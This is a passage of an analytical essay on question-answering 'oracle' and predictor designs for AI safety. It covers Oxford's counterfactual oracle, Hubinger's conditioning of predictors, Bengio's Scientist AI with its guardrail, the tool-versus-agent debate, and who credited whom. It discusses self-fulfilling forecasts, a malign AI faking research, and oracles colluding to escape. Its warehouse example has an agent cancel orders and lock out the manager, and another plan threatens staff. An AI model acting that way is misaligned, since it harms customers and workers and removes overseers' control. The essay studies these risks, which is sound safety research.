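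### Asking about the past, or ignoring consequences

A prediction about last year can't cause anything that happened last year. If a model's training data ends in December and developers finish building it in June, users could limit their questions to the months in between. This would avoid ordinary self-fulfilling predictions but leave a very short period in which to find useful research. Asking about an alternative past allows longer periods but conflicts with the model's training data.

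Both versions depend on the model treating itself as outside the period it describes. If the model also treats its own existence as evidence, it might favour histories that lead to its construction and end up predicting its own output, which users were trying to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the predictions would be self-fulfilling only in the imagined world. Predictions that would be self-fulfilling in many worlds could still be dangerous in ours. Similar models might also have existed in the period, in which case the problem of correlated answers would remain.

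Ideally, the predictor would ignore its own influence, whatever it was asked. Hubinger and colleagues call this consequence-blindness, a term they take from Hudson and others. The petrol forecaster, for example, would treat the chance of a shortage as a fixed number. Consequence-blindness is harder to define in general, because a prediction can affect the world through its readers, through other AIs that anticipate it, and through past or future versions of the same model. It can also change which questions people ask next. A model could be blind to some of these effects and still exploit others.

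What a model takes into account when predicting would depend on how it reasons. A model that considered only what its answer causes would ignore an identical copy of itself, but would still consider its effect on readers. A more restricted version would also ignore its influence on other agents. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can control which kind of reasoning a network learns, or that ordinary training would favour the safe kind. Wei Dai raised a similar doubt about the counterfactual oracle in 2019.

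### Letting ordinary software choose the fixed point

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead lets the Predictor take the effects of its answers into account. Developers must train it to forecast those effects when asked, without letting them feed back into its training.

The question takes the form "What is the chance of y, if the system releases the answer q?" The paper treats the release as an intervention rather than as news. If a careful forecaster publishes a high risk of a petrol shortage, that suggests she saw low stocks. If someone sets the forecast to a high number by hand, it gives no information about the stocks, but people will still rush to buy petrol. The Predictor should therefore update its estimates of what happens after the release, but not its estimates of the past.

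The software around the Predictor can then try different values of q and look for one that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, the system releases q)

This is the same fixed-point condition. In the petrol example, the Predictor would forecast 55% if 50% were released, and 60% if 60% were released. The system in the 2026 paper would therefore publish 60%, while the 2017 oracle would give 50%. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions, but only 60% remains correct after people read it.

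If there are several fixed points, the software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, it could choose the 10% forecast because the bank is then likely to survive. If there is no fixed point, it can release the forecast closest to the probability that would result from releasing it. This wouldn't help in the pandemic example, where even the best single forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points, so withholding the answer or giving a conditional forecast would be better.

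Moving the choice out of the neural network seems an improvement, because an auditor can read a rule more easily than a network's parameters. But someone still has to write the rule, and for the bank that means deciding which future to bring about. Searching for a fixed point is also much easier for a single probability than for a long research report, because a report can affect its readers in many more ways.

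The method requires the Predictor to correctly predict reactions it may never have seen. The paper suggests creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. This would give the system some evidence about forecasts that people read, much as erasures give the 2017 oracle evidence about forecasts that nobody reads. It is an open question whether lessons from these toy examples would apply to a financial panic.

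### When a forecast's influence matters

Many questions escape the problem. Publishing a forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather, the truth of a theorem or the boiling point of a compound. Even when there is some influence, the incentive to mislead can be tiny. The next table keeps the fixed point at 60% and varies how far the true chance moves when the forecast rises by 10 points:

| Movement in the true chance | Best report under squared error | True chance after that report |
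| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 1 point | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 3 points | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 5 points | 100% | 80% |

An error of a tenth of a point would be too small to distinguish from a forecaster's ordinary mistakes. The distortion becomes serious when many people trust the same forecast and can act before the outcome, as they can with markets, elections and epidemics. A widely used AI's forecasts would meet those conditions more often than a human pundit's, and its influence would grow as it proved more reliable.

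Removing the influence from the question has a drawback, already visible in the 2017 experiment with 26 companies. If the petrol oracle reports 50% and people read it, the true chance becomes 55%. The 50% figure is right for a refinery deciding whether to build up stocks before anyone publishes a warning, but wrong for a driver deciding what to do after hearing the warning.

A guardrail has to estimate the chance of harm if an action goes ahead. An unconditional forecast would defeat itself, because if the guardrail forecast a 90% chance of harm and operators blocked the action, the harm wouldn't happen. When the action is the release of the guardrail's own answer, the estimate has to include the consequences of people reading that answer, so a forecast for a world where nobody reads it can't be used instead.

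## Whether a predictor is useful enough and stays a predictor in use

Even a predictor that handles the effects of its own predictions only provides information, which somebody has to act on. Critics of oracles have long argued that most of the value comes from acting. If they are right, companies will build agents even when safer designs are available, or they will turn a safe predictor into an agent by adding a few lines of code.

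### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early case for AI that only provides information. He made it while explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

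Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarizes the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and he expected the same of general AI. He saw the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had studied as an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool, he thought, has no motive to trick anyone.

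People could also use a tool to test a proposed goal, by seeing which plans that goal would favor before any machine pursued it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team switched on a superintelligent agent, even if 100 experts had checked its goals, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post responding to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would only list the plans, and people would reject the first.

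Yudkowsky replied that the summary was harder to produce than it sounded. A driver can understand a route at a glance, but nobody can check unaided that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. The machine therefore has to select what to show people, and the obvious rules for selecting it depend on what people will believe or do afterwards. If the machine selected explanations by how good their results were, it might give a false explanation that led people to act well.

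This is a strong objection to the summary, but it doesn't show that a machine must want something to calculate the best action. Scientist AI partly avoids the problem by returning a probability, which requires much less selection than a summary.

Karnofsky found tools attractive because they separate summarizing from executing, but that separation also makes them easy to convert into agents. If a single instruction distinguishes the two, anyone with access to the code can change it. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about this part of his critique, one commenter writes, "Tools can be used to build agents." Another points out that people already use both search engines and cleaning robots, and sees no reason why demand for agents would fall.

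Karnofsky had heard the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer willing to do so would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of safe goals. He recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but in making it he concedes that inventing a safe tool doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent.

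### The cost of waiting for people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools both economically and in intelligence. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

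The pressure to remove the overseer therefore grows as the AI improves. If an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it, removing the person doubles the speed. If a later AI needs only ten seconds, removing the person makes the process 61 times faster.

Human checking may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But a chess program's advice is easy to test because the game soon produces a result. A person who vetoes a harmful action may be useful in a way that measures of speed or success don't capture.

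Branwen also makes a more ambitious argument about intelligence, that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool because an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it doesn't account for the harm an agent might do. He adds that agency makes learning more efficient, because a system can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which experiments to run.

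Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of a picture deserves attention. A system can make those choices without preferring one state of the world to another, so they aren't the kind of agency that worries Bengio. Experiments are different. Branwen reports that trials which adapt to their early results can be more efficient, by 50% or more, than trials that divide their effort equally. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* concludes that Bengio's team will always trail labs that let their AIs explore.

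How far behind safety-minded developers fall should depend on the field. Waiting a week for someone to approve Scientist AI's suggested experiment would hardly matter in medicine, where a trial can take years, but waiting for a person would waste almost all the available time in software, where a program can run thousands of tests in a minute. Unfortunately, AI research is largely software, so the delay would be a serious handicap in the field where these developers most need to keep up.

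### Competing by predicting people

Armstrong and O'Rorke avoided much of this competition by restricting their oracles to questions whose answers somebody could check. The counterfactual oracle is badly suited to choosing actions, since people may never try a recommendation that an erasure has hidden. The low-bandwidth oracle can recommend an action from its list, as in several entries to the 2019 contest, but people would have to verify each action in a series before asking for the next. With these limits, the oracles cannot do most of the work that companies want from agents.

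Hubinger and colleagues made the bolder claim that careful prediction could match agents for long enough to help people align the next generation of models. They argued partly that a careful user would need to change little, because companies already trained language models to predict text, and in 2023 this stage used the vast majority of the computing power. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, which weakens the argument. They accept that if reinforcement learning produces something other than a predictor, developers following their approach would have to stop that training or substantially change it.

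The other part concerned ability. Agents can make long-term plans, but so can people, and a model that predicts people well can reproduce their planning. This works only up to what a group of very capable people could do. Even within that limit, a predictor may waste capacity on details like which synonym an author would choose. A prompt that specifies the style and format should reduce that waste.

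Long chains of reasoning are harder to handle. A model does best when it divides a problem into steps that are easy for a model, but a predicted human would choose steps that suit a human. A user could tell the predicted human to plan the work for an AI, but the model would then be predicting a world that contains AIs, which makes it more likely to predict text written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem overall. An assistant that predicts a helpful human will also claim to be human, which would mislead users of a commercial product.

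They also saw value in modest uses. A fairly weak model could predict what one researcher would do over a series of their best days, when rested and in a good mood. A stronger model could predict the results of releasing a new AI. People couldn't trust a forecast of a good outcome, because a malign AI might fake the evidence, but they could probably trust a forecast of disaster.

Predicting researchers' solution to a problem has an advantage over having real researchers work on it, because conditioning on success discards the futures in which they fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 10% chance of solving the alignment problem in time, and that the model assigns a 1% chance that a malign AI already exists and would fake a solution. Waiting succeeds 10% of the time. If the model is able to write a solution, and the user conditions on one existing, the probability that a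 human wrote it is 10/11, or about 91%. If the malign AI's probability were 40%, that figure would fall to 20%.

But one careless user can undo all this. Once a leading company shows that predictors work, others will probably build them too, and trying a reckless prompt costs far less than training a model. The user needn't be malicious. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of the responsible team who asks about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or checks share prices for the year they plan to retire, and gets the model's prediction of what a superintelligence would write.

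A predictor could also shorten the time available for careful work, because someone could use it to train another model to take actions that lead to futures a predicted human approves of. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be enough to produce a general AI agent. Since the predictor predicts only what its "camera" would record, such an agent might arrange for people to look happy when they aren't.

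### An agent assembled from honest answers

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists do research, serving as a guardrail for other AIs, and helping people work out how to build safer successors. None of these uses requires it to act as an agent, so critics asked what it offered people who wanted agents.

By April 2026 Bengio was describing the guardrail as a first step, to be followed by an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. He had earlier concentrated on showing that predictors without hidden goals could serve as safe oracles. When Wiblin suggested that the design might be more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said that his way of communicating it "could have been better".

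He starts from the premise that an honest predictor can answer questions about actions, such as how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. A program that queries the predictor about every available action and picks the one with the highest probability has a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. If the program also carries out the action, reports the result to the predictor and repeats the process, it is an agent.

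Suppose a company connects such a program to its warehouse and sets the goal of clearing a backlog of orders by Friday. The Predictor's answers might be as follows:

| Action | Chance of clearing the backlog | Chance of clearing it and delivering every order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer staff overtime | 70% | 68% |
| Hire temporary workers | 60% | 59% |
| Cancel the oldest orders | 95% | 0% |
| Cancel them and lock the manager out of the system | 99% | 0% |

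If the program uses only the first column of percentages, it cancels the orders and locks out the manager, who might otherwise restore them. It does this because the Predictor correctly estimated that the backlog is more likely to disappear if nobody can interfere, not because the Predictor has a goal of resisting human control.

With the delivery condition added, the program offers overtime. On Wednesday it queries the Predictor again, adding that half the staff have refused. The Predictor now gives overtime a 30% chance and temporary workers 45%, so the program hires temporary workers. The combined system has kept pursuing its goal and worked around an obstacle, although the Predictor has no memory of Monday and no goal for the warehouse.

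A system that picks the action most likely to both succeed and avoid harm can still pick a risky one. An action that always succeeds but harms someone 10% of the time scores 90%, which beats a harmless action that succeeds 80% of the time. The system therefore also needs a guardrail that blocks any action whose chance of harm exceeds a set limit, such as 1%.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves its bound only for the Predictor. The paper explicitly leaves out the safety of agents built on top of it, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious queries, and systems of interacting Predictors. In the interview, Bengio said he could reuse the mathematics for an agent by modifying how the Predictor is trained, but the paper contains no proof for agents.

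It does offer a division of labour. The surrounding software, which the paper calls the Scaffold, supplies any agency the system needs and has to choose by explicit, audited criteria. In the warehouse, people could read the goal in the program's code and examine a record of every option it considered. A company that trains an agent by rewarding successful outcomes can't inspect the resulting goals this way, because they are somewhere in the network's parameters. The guardrail also removes much of the delay in Branwen's economic argument, because it checks actions automatically and people don't have to approve each one.

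The software must also supply the values. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. Someone therefore has to define the harmful event H that the guardrail checks for. The 2026 paper says that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It accepts an imperfect H because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

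That reasoning is weaker for an agent, because the program searches for any plan that serves its goal and passes the guardrail, and it may find one that the definition wrongly allows. If H covers undelivered orders but not the treatment of staff, the best remaining plan may be to threaten to dismiss anyone who refuses overtime. A user who asks the Predictor a single question hasn't searched through hundreds of plans for one that the definition fails to cover.

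Searching also makes honest errors worse. Suppose a program compares plans that are all equally good, and the Predictor's estimates of their chances of success have independent random errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The average estimate is correct, but the program picks the highest:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the chosen plan |
| --- | --- |
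| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points |

The same thing can happen with estimates of harm. If dangerous plans tend to be more effective, the search will favour those whose danger the Predictor has underestimated. This doesn't require a hidden goal, and the theorem doesn't cover errors that arise without one. Comparing fewer plans or requiring a wider safety margin would help, but would also make the agent less useful.

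*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a simpler version of the problem. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the system returns a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold the list if it detected the danger. But the user might want the agent anyway, and another company might already be selling one.

Commercial pressure could also lead a company to break the conditions on training. A company running the warehouse agent would soon have thousands of records of which recommendations had worked. Rewarding the Predictor for the successful ones would be the obvious way to improve the product, but it would break the 2026 paper's ban on training for outcomes and remove the main reason to expect the Predictor to have no goals of its own.

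### The market for agents

In the April interview, Bengio said that people were demanding and building agents with goals, and that companies already used guardrails to monitor agents they didn't trust.

According to Wiblin's notes to the interview, the leading AI companies are also trying to have current models design their successors as soon as possible. Bengio most urgently asked them not to use untrusted AI systems for this. Wiblin thought they would probably do so anyway, and would feel reassured when an AI monitoring itself reported nothing wrong.

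Bengio argues that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand the approach, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. The mathematics is now public, but it concerns safety and accuracy in principle, and a company deciding whether to switch would want to see a large trained system perform well.

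Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might gamble on the design, and Bengio found this plausible. When asked what would happen if the work came too late, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justified trying, even without a guarantee of success. That is a good reason to fund the research alongside other approaches, but it isn't evidence that the design can catch up.

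Bengio doesn't claim that a better design would be enough. Someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control. Like Karnofsky in 2012, he therefore looks to restrictions on people as well as machines. He proposes a treaty requiring countries that develop advanced AI to do so safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

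## What the later authors took from the Oxford papers

Two groups can arrive at the same design independently, because there are a limited number of ways to get honest answers from a powerful machine. The best evidence of borrowing is a citation of an Oxford paper at the point where the later authors use its idea. Citing the paper for something more general is weaker evidence, as are shared authors, acknowledgements and old discussions. The case for independence is strongest when the later authors name a different source, especially one with no connection to Oxford.

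Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Authors sometimes finish a design, notice that it resembles an older one, and then cite it. AI safety researchers also exchange many ideas in conversation and forum comments, so a missing citation doesn't prove that someone had never heard of an idea.

### The 2023 paper and the 2019 discussion

Hubinger and colleagues give the clearest credit. When they suggest conditioning a model on a random number that means people should ignore the model's output, they cite Armstrong and O'Rorke and call the device "closely related to the idea of a counterfactual oracle". That wording leaves open whether they took the device from Armstrong and O'Rorke or thought of it themselves and then noticed the similarity.

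However, Hubinger, the first author, already knew the older design. He had discussed it in the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post about counterfactual oracles, more than three years before the 2023 paper, which lists that post in its bibliography. One of his co-authors could still have invented the design independently.

Armstrong and Hubinger were also both connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticized. The 2017 paper lists it as Armstrong's second affiliation, and Hubinger began the research for the 2023 paper while he worked there. This adds little to the evidence from the 2019 comments, because people at the same institute don't necessarily read each other's papers.

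The 2023 paper's acknowledgments list 22 people, but not Armstrong or O'Rorke. Those listed include Paul Christiano, who also commented on Dai's post, and Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that diagrammed the counterfactual oracle. So at least three people who wrote or commented on the 2023 paper had already thought about the Oxford design.

Hubinger's team kept the supposition that nobody acts on the answer but left out the reward and training method that went with it. They used the supposition against just one of the many problems they discuss.

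### Where the conditioning proposal came from

The 2023 paper drew mainly on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Hubinger and colleagues took from it the idea of a predictor that has information its cameras don't show. They agree with the report that anyone who used such a predictor to choose actions directly would probably need access to that information. Their own contribution was to look for other uses that don't need this access.

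Hubinger's team took the idea of steering a language model through its prompt partly from Janus, a pseudonymous writer. In 2021 Janus called language models "multiverse generators", because a prompt picks out the possible worlds in which that text exists and the model then generates ways those worlds might continue. The team accepts this description but adds that these worlds exist only in the model's expectations.

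Janus also supplied one of their two main reasons for optimism. The "prediction orthogonality thesis", from the 2022 post *Simulators*, holds that a predictor can imitate agents with almost any goal. If so, users may be able to direct a predictor towards work they want, but it can also imitate a malign AI. Adam Jermyn, the paper's second author, had also published a post called *Conditioning Generative Models* in 2022, and none of this work needed a theory of oracles.

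It's harder to say where the later authors got the requirement that a predictor should optimize only its present answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke had called this crucial for the low-bandwidth oracle. The 2023 paper also assumes a model with this property, called myopia. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts unless it was predicting an agent that would. For more on myopia, the paper cites a research agenda that Hubinger published in 2022.

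Hubinger had argued about the same requirement in the comments on Dai's post, so his work may be less independent than the citations alone suggest, though he may already have had the idea by then. "Parallel" seems the fairest description of the two lines of work, as long as it doesn't imply that there was no contact between them.

### What Bengio's team credited to Oxford

When Bengio and colleagues define Scientist AI, they describe it as "similar to the previously studied notions of AI oracles" and cite the Oxford papers of 2012 and 2017. In the same sentence, they mention generative flow networks, the method they hope to use for inference. They therefore credit the Oxford papers for the general kind of system and recent machine learning research for a way to build it.

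Bengio's team draws more specifically on the Oxford work in a later passage about how agency might emerge by accident. They remark that an AI which only answers questions "is not a new idea", then cite the 2017 paper again for the point that such a system may still count as an agent, because its users act on what it tells them. Armstrong and O'Rorke started from this problem.

They suggest asking for predictions about a world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This remedy is the part of the design closest to the counterfactual oracle. Their summary of this proposal cites Perdomo and colleagues on self-fulfilling predictions. They discuss the proposal more fully two pages after citing the 2017 paper, in the same part of the report.

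Some influence seems likely, since the 2017 paper is short and about half of it concerns the counterfactual oracle. But Bengio's team could easily have reached the idea independently, because they were worried about self-fulfilling predictions and wanted a system built from causal models, which people commonly use to ask what would have happened under different circumstances.

### Bengio's earlier research

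The methods behind Scientist AI have their own history. Emmanuel Bengio and others, including Yoshua Bengio, introduced generative flow networks in 2021. In 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, used them to generate possible causal structures in proportion to their posterior probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites the 2022 work as an early implementation.

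In 2024 Edward Hu, Bengio and others applied the same method to language models. They treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as unobserved, then trained a model to generate such chains in proportion to their posterior probability. So before the 2025 proposal appeared, Bengio's collaborators had already built small systems that did two of the jobs it describes, proposing causal theories and proposing explanations for answers.

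The emphasis on consistency in the 2026 paper comes from Oliver Richardson, its second author. In work from 2022 and in his 2024 doctoral thesis at Cornell, he developed the view that a training loss measures the inconsistency in a set of probabilistic beliefs. The 2026 paper cites both when describing a training process meant only to remove inconsistencies the system couldn't justify.

The 2026 authors drew on other machine learning research for predictions that affect their own outcomes. They cite Perdomo's work for the possibility of several fixed points. They treat a released answer as an intervention, citing 2021 work by Pedro Ortega and others on models that mistake their own outputs for evidence. Three years before Perdomo's paper, Armstrong and O'Rorke had programmed partly self-confirming forecasts into their experiment with 26 companies. The general idea goes back at least to 1948,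 when the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy.

Bengio's work and the 2023 paper both draw on the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Hubinger's team tried to work around the problem described there, while Bengio and colleagues tried to solve part of it. Both groups start from the gap between what is written and what is true, and their common source explains this shared starting point better than anything in the Oxford papers does.

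### A credit that may belong to Oxford

The 2026 paper's introduction says that the authors "take inspiration from the counter-factual disconnection approach" of James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy. This citation is puzzling because their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) is about keeping an AI securely confined while people test it. The guidelines include neither a reward that depends on unread answers nor a prediction of a world without the AI's answer.

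The description fits the counterfactual oracle much better. Yet the 2026 bibliography doesn't include Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, although it does include the 2012 Oxford study. (The 2023 paper on conditioning is missing too.)

A mix-up between two 2017 papers would explain this. The 2026 paper's sentence on earlier oracle research cites the 2012 Oxford study, Babcock's guidelines, and a paper by Manuel Alfonseca and others arguing that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Armstrong and O'Rorke cite the same three works at the start of their paper. The 2026 bibliography also lists the Babcock and Alfonseca papers in a format it uses for no other entries, and Armstrong and O'Rorke's bibliography uses that format for both.

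This evidence is only circumstantial. A widely used computer science database produces the same format, and anyone surveying the subject might choose those three works. The 2026 authors may also have been thinking of something else that Babcock and his co-authors wrote or said. Still, it seems more likely that the credit is misplaced than that a set of security guidelines contains a counterfactual proposal.

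Ignorance probably doesn't explain why the 2026 paper leaves out the Oxford paper. Six of its 16 authors, including Bengio, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that cites the Oxford paper, and the 2026 paper refers readers to the 2025 paper several times.

The 2026 authors say that earlier researchers tried to contain a superintelligence that was already complete, whereas they want to train a system that is unlikely ever to develop preferences. This description is fair to most work on confinement, but less fair to the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke started with a complete reward-maximizer, but they too were trying to remove the motive for causing harm.

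### The short list of answers disappears

The low-bandwidth oracle had much less influence. The 2023 citation concerns the counterfactual design. The 2025 passages credit oracles in general, and Scientist AI lacks the low-bandwidth oracle's list of permitted answers. The 2026 paper doesn't cite Armstrong and O'Rorke.

The idea of limiting an AI's answers also predates Armstrong and O'Rorke. Babcock and colleagues mention a proposal by Yampolskiy to allow only a small number of yes-or-no answers, which would leave the AI little room to manipulate anyone. The 2017 Oxford paper cites Yampolskiy for the general idea of confining an AI and uses a yes-or-no oracle as its most extreme example. It added the longer list of reviewed answers, the reward for a good choice, and the analysis of how several such oracles could work together to escape.

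The design probably faded because later researchers wanted long outputs, and nobody could review every possible long output in advance. Hubinger's team hoped to get whole research papers, and Bengio's team wanted detailed explanations.

### People who connect the groups

Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Bengio papers, is the most direct personal link to Oxford. Both papers list him at the University of California, Berkeley, but he earlier studied for his doctorate at Oxford. With Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, he proposed "boxed myopic AI" in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). In that design, an operator sits in a sealed room with a system that maximizes only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the system causes outside can increase that reward. For much the same reason, the counterfactual oracle shuts down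 before anyone reads its answer.

Cohen could have brought oracle research to Bengio's team, but so could anyone who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Cohen also published an argument with Hutter in 2022 that advanced agents will interfere with their own rewards, and the 2025 paper cites it in its case against building agents. That contribution is documented, but neither paper says who suggested the passages on oracles.

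Matt MacDermott is a less direct link. He co-authored the 2025 paper while at Imperial College London and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, and the 2026 authors thank him for his comments. He had worked on causal models of agents with Tom Everitt, who had led the work of diagramming the counterfactual oracle. The idea that a prediction is safer when no causal path leads from it to the system's reward could plausibly have come through him. But Bengio had been working on causal models for years and could have reached the same idea without him.

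David Hyland, another of the 2026 authors, lists the University of Oxford as his affiliation. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed two years earlier, so his affiliation isn't evidence of a link to Armstrong's work.

### Whether the institute's closure mattered

Armstrong worked on oracles at the Future of Humanity Institute from at least 2012 to 2020, when he announced the results of his contest. In February 2022 he said he was leaving to co-found a company, Aligned AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

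The institute's closure can't explain anything about the 2023 paper, which came out 15 months earlier. The 2025 paper from Bengio's team, published ten months after the closure, cites both Oxford papers, while the team's 2026 paper omits one of them. Both came out after the institute closed, so something else must explain why they treat the Oxford work differently.

But the institute began to decline well before 2024. It reported that Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, the year of the contest results. A growing institute might have hired someone to develop the two designs or test them on language models, but there is no evidence that anyone had planned such work. Armstrong's departure in 2022 seems a more direct reason why nobody there continued the research. By then, researchers elsewhere were already studying language models as predictors.

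The table separates ideas later authors credited to the Oxford papers from those they reached in parallel. "Absent" means an idea is missing from either the Oxford papers or the later designs, as stated.

| Idea | First statement found | Later form | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI that only answers questions | Bostrom's term, studied at Oxford in 2012 | Scientist AI, 2025 and 2026 | Credited |
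| Answers can affect the world even from a perfect box | Oxford, 2012 and 2017 | Warning about accidental agency, 2025 | Credited |
| Predict a world where nobody reads the answer | Oxford, 2017 | Random number in a prompt, 2023 | Credited |
| The same idea | Oxford, 2017 | Questions about a world the AI doesn't affect, 2025 | Partly credited, through citations for oracles in general |
| The same idea | Oxford, 2017 | "Counter-factual disconnection", 2026 | Credited to Babcock, probably by mistake |
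| A short list of reviewed answers | Yampolskiy's yes-or-no limit, then the Oxford list of 2017 | None | Absent from the later designs |
| Care only about the present answer | Oxford, 2017 | Myopic prediction, 2023 | Parallel, though Hubinger knew the oracle debate |
| Forecasts that change their own outcomes | Merton, 1948; in an oracle experiment, Oxford, 2017 | Fixed points, 2025 and 2026 | Parallel, through Perdomo |
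| Steer a text predictor with a prompt | Janus, 2021 | Conditioning, 2023 | Absent from the Oxford papers |
| A predictor may know more than its data shows | Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021 | Careful prompts in 2023; probabilities for unobserved facts in 2025 | Absent from the Oxford papers |
| Learn to generate theories in proportion to their probability | Bengio and collaborators, 2021 and 2022 | The world model, 2025 | Absent from the Oxford papers |
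| Treat training loss as inconsistency | Richardson, 2022 | The Predictor's training, 2026 | Absent from the Oxford papers |
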